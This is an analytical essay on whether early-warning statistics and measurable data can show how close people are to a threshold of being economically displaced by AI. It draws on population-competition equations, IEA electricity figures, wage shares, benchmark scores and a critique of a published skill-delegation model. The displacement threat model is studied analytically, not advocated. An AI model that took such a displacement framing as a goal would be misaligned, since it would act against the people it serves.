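With r = 0.02 a year and K = 10, the fixed-draw model has its fold at h = 0.05, and the warning signs develop as follows.

| AI's draw h | Recovery rate λ | Return time in years | Yearly autocorrelation | Variance relative to h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 50 | 0.980 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.0089 | 112 | 0.991 | 2.2 |
| 0.049 | 0.0028 | 354 | 0.997 | 7.1 |

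The recovery rate changes a great deal, but the yearly autocorrelation hardly changes because it starts so close to 1. Detecting a rise from a known value of 0.980 to 0.991 would take roughly 1,300 years of annual data. That is the number of observations n at which the difference of 0.011 equals two standard errors, given that the standard error of an estimate is about √((1 − ρ²)/n), where ρ is the autocorrelation. Even with that much data, the test would miss the change about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the two-standard-error cutoff as above it. If the earlier value must also be estimated, each of the two periods must last about 1,900 years.

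With 50 years of data, the formula gives a standard error of 0.028, more than twice the difference in question. The calculation also requires AI's draw to stay constant while the data accumulate. In the same model, a draw of 0.06 takes everything people have in about 510 years, so the collapse could be over long before there were enough data to predict it.

Variance looks more promising because it more than doubles between h = 0 and h = 0.04, but a 50-year record covers at most one return time, which is far too little to estimate a variance. A rise in variance could also have other causes. If wars and recessions became 50 per cent larger for unrelated reasons, variance would rise by a factor of 2.25, almost exactly as much as it does when h increases from 0 to 0.04.

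### Whether faster series would help

Measuring more often would not shorten the 1,300 years of data needed. Monthly data would give about 15,700 observations over that period, but successive months resemble each other even more than successive years do, which cancels the gain from the extra observations. The precision of the estimate depends on how many return times the record covers, here about 26, not on how many observations it contains.

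Frequent measurement can produce false warnings. A common procedure computes the variance or autocorrelation in a window that slides along the time series, then tests whether the results trend upwards. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that the usual test assumes independent points, but finely sampled data and overlapping windows both produce correlated ones. With enough data, the test finds a significant trend whether or not there is a warning signal. The choice of window is also arbitrary and can change the result.

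The length of record required is proportional to the return time, so a process that recovers faster needs a shorter one. If people's holdings could regrow at 200 per cent a year instead of 2, thirteen years of data would be enough. Prices and investment recover on that scale or faster, and data on them are plentiful, but I think they could serve as warning signs only under some demanding assumptions.

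The most important condition is that the fast process must itself be losing stability. Suppose the price of land depends on how much people hold and returns to its usual level within a month of a shock. It will still recover that quickly when people are close to the fold, because the weakening feedback runs through their holdings. The slow recovery of those holdings would appear in the price only as a long drift, which would take centuries to measure. Prices would give warning if the destabilizing feedback ran at market speed, for example if people short of money sold land to AI operators, lost the income from it, and had to sell more the next month.

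Strong competition gives a more extreme case of watching the wrong variable. There, people live almost without AI until AI's carrying capacity reaches 15. If AI's uncrowded growth rate is 30 per cent a year, a small AI population declines at 15 per cent a year when the carrying capacity is 10, but at only 2.1 per cent when it is 14. This critical slowing down appears only in the AI population. The human population recovers from a loss at 2 per cent a year in both cases, so data on its recovery would not reveal the threshold. Records of how long failed AI ventures take to disappear might show the slowing.

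Autocorrelation is also a poor warning sign in the prices of traded assets. If traders could see that a price was going to recover, they would buy at once and it would recover immediately. Prices therefore move much like a random walk, whose daily autocorrelation is close to 1 with or without a threshold. This is less of a problem for goods that are hard to store.

The shocks must also keep the same statistical properties throughout. If investment booms start to last three years instead of one because of how firms finance them, the autocorrelation of investment rises even though its recovery rate is unchanged. AI's use of resources would also have to stay roughly constant for all thirteen years, which is a long time for AI even though it is a short statistical record.

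### Slowing without a threshold, and thresholds without slowing

Even if measurements show a clear slowdown, we can infer little from it about what is coming. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) show this in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, where they simulated vegetation under increasing grazing. With a carrying capacity of 10, the vegetation collapsed through a fold. With 5.2 it declined sharply but continuously, and with 2 it declined gently without any bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gentle one. They also rose before a transcritical bifurcation and before the onset of regular oscillations.

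"Non-catastrophic" here means continuous, not harmless. Kéfi and colleagues include the classical competition equations, in which a transcritical bifurcation drives one species extinct.

The small terms that move or remove this threshold make the signal even harder to interpret, because the same recovery rate can precede different outcomes. In the weak-competition example, with AI at its equilibrium, suppose an observer finds that people's recovery rate has fallen to 0.00245. In the original equations, AI's carrying capacity is then 17.55, and people will decline smoothly to zero as it rises to 20. If people also lose 0.001 units a year, the carrying capacity is about 16.5, and they will collapse suddenly when it reaches 17.55. If they instead receive 0.001 units a year, the carrying capacity is 20, there is no threshold ahead, and recovery will speed up again as the capacity rises further.

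Kéfi and colleagues suggest looking at the populations as well as their fluctuations. Before a transcritical extinction, a population visibly declines toward zero, while before a fold the change in the population usually goes unnoticed. They also stress that the indicators don't measure the distance to a transition and can be interpreted only against a baseline. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transition.

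The opposite failure is a transition without any warning signal. Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, start from the usual picture of a ball in a valley that flattens before it disappears. They argue that systems with nonlinear growth in a variable environment often have no such smooth landscape, and that those without one will not show the typical signs. They illustrate this with simulations of several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions.

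An invented example shows a simpler way for this to happen. Suppose people's institutions work normally as long as they hold more than 5 units, and fail completely below that:

H' = 0.02(10 − H) − h if H is above 5

H' = −h otherwise

People's holdings settle at 10 − 50h, where h is AI's draw. At a draw of 0.1, their holdings reach 5 units and then collapse to zero. Until then, they recover from disturbances at a constant rate of 0.02, so their fluctuations don't change as the threshold approaches. Watching for slower recovery is useful only if human institutions weaken gradually instead of failing like this, and whether they do is an empirical question.

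Recovery also does not reliably slow before tipping caused by a single large shock or by overly fast change, since neither requires a parameter to come near a bifurcation. In some systems, the warning signs are the reverse of what the theory predicts. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe work by Titus and Watson on cases where a slow change narrows the valley instead of flattening it. Recovery then gets faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall as the transition approaches, so an observer looking for slowing would think the system was becoming safer.

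### Collapses chosen after the fact

Researchers often test the signals on records of systems known to have collapsed, such as lakes, fisheries or past climates. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that this choice makes the signals look better than they are. The fallacy takes its name from court cases. In *People v. Collins*, decided in California in 1968, an expert estimated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. Lower courts convicted, but in a region of millions, a few innocent people may also match.

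Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population with an Allee threshold and kept every parameter fixed, so no bifurcation was approaching. They selected 266 runs in which the population collapsed by chance and examined the data from just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these runs than in a random sample of the simulations.

A population being pulled back towards its equilibrium can reach the threshold only through an unusual run of random shocks in the same direction. Such a run looks autocorrelated and raises the variance. This should not count as a successful warning, even though the population collapsed, because recovery was still the most likely outcome when the alarm would have sounded.

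They had better results from fitting an explicit model of a population approaching a fold. This method did not detect a real approach in any of the 266 runs. They don't claim that it is immune to the bias, and they note that experiments with replicates, such as those with the yeast and the water fleas, avoid the bias altogether.

The same reasoning applies when someone monitors many systems and thresholds are rare. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis of field data in which threshold-type responses were rarely detectable. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 systems are approaching a threshold, and that a test detects 95 per cent of these but gives false alarms for 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Anyone who checks a few hundred economic series for slowing faces the same problem.

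### Forecasting the date

A few methods are meant to estimate where the threshold lies as well as detect that one is approaching. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses the way variance rises near a bifurcation. If u is the changing parameter and u_c its critical value, variance grows in proportion to 1/√(u_c − u) near a fold and to 1/(u_c − u) near a transcritical bifurcation. Halving the remaining distance to u_c therefore raises the variance by 41 per cent near a fold and doubles it near a transcritical bifurcation.

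Masuda's method takes 100 observations at each value of the parameter and computes their variance. It then fits the variances with a straight line and with a curve that goes to infinity at some parameter value, which is the predicted threshold. It raises an alarm once the curve has fitted much better than the line at three parameter values in a row.

In simulations of several systems, the method detected the approaching bifurcation in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs of a process whose variance rises linearly, or in 100 runs of the grazing model that declines without a bifurcation. The older trend statistic did badly on the linear process, where its average score was higher than for any of the systems with real bifurcations.

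Locating the threshold was much harder. Masuda counted a prediction as accurate if its error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting value to the threshold. Between 21 and 91 per cent of predictions were accurate, depending on the system. Early alarms, which are the most useful, tended to place the threshold too close. When the shocks were correlated over time and the parameter values were unevenly spaced and unknown, only 32 per cent of predictions were accurate. The shape of the curve could in principle also distinguish a fold from a transcritical bifurcation, but the estimates varied too much from run to run to do this.

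Masuda did not apply the method to real data, because experimental evidence that variance rises in this way is still limited. The method needs data from at least ten parameter values before it can give a warning. With one observation a year of people's holdings, collecting that data would take 1,000 years.

Climate scientists have tried to predict the dates of tipping points for longer. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) covers how to predict a future tipping time from the past record alone, and describes an "excellent prediction", based on Pacific sediment cores, of the end of the planet's greenhouse state about 34 million years ago. The prosecutor's fallacy applies to this prediction because the event was already known to have happened. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) examines whether large climate transitions can be anticipated with present knowledge, and notes that the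 studies it discusses assume a saddle-node bifurcation from the start.

The fixed-draw model shows how much the predicted time to the threshold depends on that assumption. Suppose AI's draw rises steadily from 0 to 0.04 over a century, and an observer knows the exact recovery rate at the equilibrium at the start (0.020) and at the end (0.0089). An observer who assumed a fold, where the square of the recovery rate falls linearly, would extend that line to zero and correctly predict the threshold in another 25 years. If the observer instead assumed a transcritical bifurcation, where the recovery rate itself falls linearly, the prediction would be 81 years.

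If the later recovery rate could be off by a third in either direction, the forecast would range from 10 to 55 years under the first assumption and from 42 to 148 years under the second. Reducing the standard error to a third would take about 2,000 years of data at a constant draw.

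## Measurable quantities that might show how close humans and AI are to a threshold

Anyone who could measure the parameters of the competition equations could estimate how close the threshold is without waiting centuries for changes in variance or autocorrelation. The point at which people can no longer recover depends on only three parameters: AI's carrying capacity K_A, the human carrying capacity K_H, and the competition coefficient a. Published figures on electricity, prices and wages give only indirect evidence about all three.

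### The growth rate that nobody can observe yet

Whether people can persist beside AI depends on the human invasion growth rate, r_H(1 − aK_A/K_H), which is the per-person growth rate of a small human population when AI has already reached K_A. Today an observer can see only the current rate, r_H(1 − (H + aA)/K_H), while people hold nearly all the resources and AI may be far below K_A. A biologist can measure an invasion growth rate by putting a few animals into a tube full of their competitors, but the equivalent conditions for humans and AI would not exist until AI had almost displaced people.

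A region crowded with data centres is a poor small-scale substitute for the whole world, because people there buy food and goods from elsewhere and can move away. In Northern Virginia, for example, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds what the grid can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). But supplies from outside act like the steady transfer that removed the threshold in the weak-competition example, so people could do well in Virginia even if they could not survive in a whole world like it.

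AI's invasion growth rate is easier to observe, because AI was rare until recently. The International Energy Agency's report overview *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If this growth is self-sustaining, K_A is already above bK_H, the level at which AI can enter a human world. Under weak competition, humans and AI would then begin to coexist, but under strong competition this level is the abrupt threshold, and AI would already be displacing people. The growth figure is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

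The growth may also not be self-sustaining. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so its pace depends on capital markets and on what investors expect to earn. A population funded by outside money can grow for a while even if its growth rate without that money is negative.

### Data centres' share of electricity

The IEA estimates that all data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17 per cent, and projects that they will consume 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency's later World Energy Outlook raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh.

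Data centres' present share of the world's electricity depends on the total used. It is 1.5 per cent of world generation, which was 32,402 TWh in 2025 according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), and 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,200 TWh according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) cites a think tank's estimate of nearly 2 per cent. Much of this electricity runs ordinary websites, storage and business software, so AI's share is smaller.

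In the competition equations, this figure estimates A, the present amount of AI. The threshold depends on K_A, the amount at which AI would settle, which is hard to estimate from early growth. For example, growth of 17 per cent a year at 485 TWh fits an uncrowded growth rate of 17.4 per cent with a ceiling of 20,000 TWh as well as it fits a rate of 22.4 per cent with a ceiling of 2,000 TWh. The two cases could be told apart later, because at 950 TWh growth would be 17 per cent in the first and 12 per cent in the second.

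Growth can also slow for other reasons. The IEA's projection to 2030 implies average growth of about 14 per cent a year, and the agency expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to limit data centre growth. An observer who took this slowdown for a natural ceiling would underestimate K_A, and growth could pick up again once factories met demand.

A rising AI share also doesn't mean that people get less. Down To Earth reports a forecast of 33,600 TWh for world electricity consumption in 2030. Subtracting the IEA's data-centre figures from total consumption leaves about 27,700 TWh for everything else in 2025 and 32,650 TWh in 2030. The rest of the world would gain more than ten times as much electricity as data centres, even as its share of the total fell. The equations predict a falling human share on the way to either stable coexistence or displacement.

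Electricity use is also an inconsistent measure of competition for jobs, because a terawatt-hour used for AI in 2026 doesn't represent the same level of competition as one in 2024, although both take the same amount from the grid. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. After a tenfold fall, AI-focused data centres with 50 per cent more electricity could run the same tasks fifteen times as often. But video generation and multi-step agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

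### Fifteen per cent against two

One simple approach is to extrapolate growth rates. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) assume that AI's energy demand grows by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent. They start from an AI share of 1.5 per cent of electricity in 2024, which appears to count all data centres as AI, and expect AI to consume as much as the rest of the world by about 2050. Their growth rates put that date closer to 2056.

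If q is AI's share of demand, these assumptions give

q' = (0.15 − 0.02) q(1 − q)

AI's share rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100 per cent. The long-run outcome would change only if the slower growth rate overtook the faster one, which is a very simple transcritical bifurcation. But both rates are fixed inputs that do not respond to prices, scarcity or each other, so nothing in the model moves them towards that point. Nachtrieb and Smith report that slower growth delays their curves without changing the outcome. I therefore read the model as describing when growing demand reaches a fixed limit, with no threshold separating coexistence from displacement.

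One of those limits is waste heat. They calculate that if all energy use grew at 15 per cent from the start, the heat from it would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. If only the 485 TWh of data-centre electricity grew at that rate, reaching the same limit would take about 106 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because both assume that growth would continue unchecked while the planet heated up.

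The model also leaves out population and agriculture. In the simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's land surface by around 2100, which would leave no room for farming, yet demand from everything other than AI keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, however small its share becomes.

### Prices and wages

Household electricity prices could help to estimate a, since they are one way AI's use of power affects people. The sign of the effect varies by place. The IEA explains that extra demand can raise prices where supply is tight and new plants are needed, and lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the same fixed costs.

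In an invented example, a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh, so grid costs are 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 5 TWh without needing new lines lowers this to 4 cents. If it needs new equipment costing $500 million a year, and all customers share the bill, the figure rises to 6 cents. It stays at 5 cents if the equipment costs $250 million a year. When no new lines are needed, a is negative for electricity bills, and AI leaves people with more money.

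The effect of data centres can look much larger in national totals than in world figures. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to *الطاقة الشمسية تتصدر نمو الإمدادات لأول مرة عالمياً* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That share refers to one year's increase rather than total consumption, and it doesn't show how much of any household's bill is due to data centres. Fuel prices can also obscure the effect of data centres on bills. Hindustan Times reports that the IEA considers the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz the largest energy supply shock in history, so a household's bill may have risen in 2026 because of gas prices rather than AI.

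If H stands for the resources people command, labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers, would be a natural but incomplete measure, because it leaves out what people own. In the invented economy based on Korinek's model, people earn half of all income as wages before machines arrive, and the population is 100. If each machine replaces four workers and people own all the land, wages fall to 17 per cent of income while the population rises to 133. If people owned no land, labour's share would also fall, but people would disappear. An economist who saw only labour's share could not tell these cases apart in their early stages.

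Workers' earnings depend on total income as well as labour's share of it. If that share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, workers earn about 8 per cent more if total income grows by 30 per cent, but about 8 per cent less if it grows by only 10 per cent. A fall in labour's share can also come from rising rents, weaker unions or a shift between industries, and national accounts don't separate these causes from the effect of AI. To find out whether people are approaching a minimum, a statistician would have to track what they can buy, counting their assets and transfers as well as their wages, and look at the poorest as well as the average.

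### Repairs without people

Mohseni's independence parameter and the self-repair ratio of Lo and Zhao both represent how much AI could keep going if people stopped helping. An operator could estimate part of this by recording how many faults a data centre fixes without human work, or how long it runs with nobody on site. No standard statistic covers the whole supply chain, which includes mines, chip factories, power stations and the people who repair them.

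The shortages that the IEA describes suggest indirectly that AI is far from independent. Its expansion is currently delayed by a lack of grid connections, permits, turbines, memory chips and capital, most of which depend on human institutions. However, these shortages don't provide a number to compare with a threshold.

Withdrawing human help for a while from the whole chain of steps that keeps AI running, and seeing what still works, would be a better test of AI's independence than counting automated steps. Suppose the chain has 100 steps, all essential, and machines can do 99 of them alone. The chain is 99 per cent automated, but without people it stops as soon as the remaining step is needed. When machines learn that step too, the automated share rises by one percentage point, while independence may rise from almost nothing to almost complete. Stocks of spare parts could make the test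 overstate independence, since a data centre with five years of spares would seem independent for five years.

### A published threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do compare real AI systems with a numerical threshold. They model skills rather than resources. H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is AI's capability. All three run from 0 to 1, so K here is not a carrying capacity. Their equations are:

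H' = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D' = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People learn at rate α on the tasks they still do and forget at rate β on the tasks they delegate. They delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). The number ε, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning again.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with 50 runs at each level of AI capability (K). Average skill ended above 0.80 for K below 0.80, at 0.594 for K = 0.85, at 0.162 for K = 0.90 and at 0.045 for K = 0.95. They place the threshold at about K = 0.85, where final skill falls most steeply as K rises, and report thresholds from 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings.

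The equations themselves have their bifurcation at K = 1, where the state with full skill and no delegation becomes unstable. The main text describes this loss of stability as smooth, while the supplement says that skill drops sharply there. A short calculation settles it. Near full skill, people lose about βD/α of their skill when they delegate a share D. Putting this into the second equation gives

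D' = D[γ(K − 1) + (γβ/α + δ)D]

The coefficient of the last D is positive, so delegation encourages more delegation. Below K = 1 there is an unstable equilibrium at a small value of D, which falls to zero as K rises to 1. Above K = 1, any delegation grows faster and faster until people delegate everything. This is the abrupt kind of transcritical bifurcation, as under strong competition. The loss would be gradual only if the coefficient were negative, in which case a stable state with a little delegation would appear just past K = 1.

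The state with no skill and complete delegation is stable at every K, so below K = 1 the outcome depends on where people start, which matters for the figure of 0.85. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks. With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the two equations without randomness lead from this start to collapse once K exceeds roughly 0.75. From another starting point in the supplement, with a skill of 0.95 and delegation of 0.02, collapse begins only at a K of about 0.96.

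Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random fluctuations that push people over the dividing line. Fluctuations may contribute, but the starting point alone can move the threshold by 0.2. The simulation also includes occasional AI failures, differences between people, and a "scope" value, absent from the equations, that sets the share of tasks AI can do at 0.7. A country would need to know its own levels of skill and delegation before it could apply the 0.85 figure to itself.

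### What the benchmarks measure

To find K for real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on a test by the score of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average the results from four tests: general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), and the US medical licensing and bar exams.

| AI model | Knowledge | Programming | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
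| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 (June 2024) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

By this measure, GPT-4 crossed the threshold in March 2023, but only narrowly. The average falls to 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result that the paper mentions.

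Because the average is capped at 1, it can't show that AI has passed the bifurcation at K = 1, however far AI surpasses people. GPT-4.1 already averages 0.96, so later systems can add at most 0.04. The choice of tests matters even more. Adding two tests on which GPT-4.1 did half as well as human experts would lower its average to 0.81, below the threshold, with no change in the AI model itself.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may overstate real competence and treat the values as upper bounds. They also say that high capability alone is not enough for collapse. A calculator, for example, has a K close to 1 but is harmless because it does only arithmetic. Comparing an average test score with 0.85 therefore assumes that AI already covers about 70 per cent of cognitive work, a figure they estimated rather than measured.

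### School scores and a missing date

The main empirical support comes from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fit their skill equation to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation explains 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters. Separate straight lines for each country explain 98.1 per cent but need 30 parameters, and the skill equation scores better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

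But the fit uses internet adoption in place of delegation and leaves out both AI capability and the second equation, so a good fit can't confirm a threshold in K. At the fitted rates, α = 0.013 and β = 0.004, skill declines almost to nothing in the long run if D stays above α/(α + β), or about 76 per cent. Sweden's internet adoption was 97 per cent in 2022, so the equation, taken literally, predicts that Swedish pupils will lose nearly all their mathematical skill over the coming centuries. More plausibly, pupils can be online without delegating their mathematics.

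The equation can also be tested on results newer than the original data. The average for OECD countries was 472 in 2022 and, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*, 463 in 2025. If β is a yearly rate, the equation predicts that even complete delegation from 2022 onwards would have lowered the score only to about 466. This error of 3 points is somewhat larger than the model's typical error of 2.45 points on the OECD average, but smaller than its largest, 5.1 points in 2018. A single error of that size doesn't refute the equation or support a collapse.

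AI may have contributed to the decline, since 46 per cent of OECD students say they use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. But The Indian Express reports that mathematics scores were already falling sharply after 2018, and that science scores stayed broadly stable between 2022 and 2025, even though chatbots could also help with science homework. Students who had learned to judge AI's answers tended to do better than frequent users without such guidance.

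The other evidence is a single measured decline in each of four fields, which is enough to estimate a forgetting rate but leaves no data to test the equation. For example, doctors' detection of growths in the bowel fell by 21 per cent after 12 weeks of AI assistance. Park and colleagues say the data support the decay rates but not yet the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

The predicted collapse also has no date, because the simulation's 200 steps do not correspond to any particular length of time. If we match the simulated forgetting rate of 0.03 per step to the measured rates, and assume that the other rates scale with it, 200 steps last nearly six years for the doctors, 50 years for navigation skills among GPS users, and 250 years for airline pilots. If GPT-4 did cross a threshold in 2023, the absence of a collapse by 2026 would be consistent with all three estimates.

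The claim that a collapse is practically irreversible is also weaker than it looks. According to the supplement, people with no skill would need approximately 2,000 steps without AI to reach a skill of 0.5, but solving the equation with the stated rates gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. At the baseline forgetting rate, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 under complete delegation takes 69 steps, so recovery is not much slower than loss. Getting everyone to stop using AI may be the harder part of recovery.

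### When policy changes the numbers

All these estimates assume that the parameters stay constant during measurement, but they can change. In August 2026, for example, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. An estimate of AI's growth in the state based on the months before the pause would no longer apply afterwards, however good the data.

If approvals resume and companies catch up, the pause delays AI's growth but doesn't change K_A. If it leads to a lasting limit on the power data centres may draw, it lowers K_A.

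Counting stalled projects would overstate how much a limit on grid connections lowers K_A. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data-centre capacity in Texas far exceeds what the state's grid can support, and that the IEA expects not all of it to be built. Some of the stalled projects would therefore never have been finished anyway. Developers can also move to another state or generate their own power. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation may be installed at data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. This is expensive, because a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Data centres that generate their own power from gas also still compete with households for fuel.

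Regulators can also change *a*. In the invented grid, if the data centre pays the $500 million for its own equipment and shares the existing costs, other customers pay 4 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6, even though AI uses the same amount of electricity in both cases.

Practice can help people keep their skills. In simulations by Park and colleagues at K = 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring two fifths raises it to 0.528. The US aviation regulator recommends that pilots fly manually more often during quiet phases of a flight.
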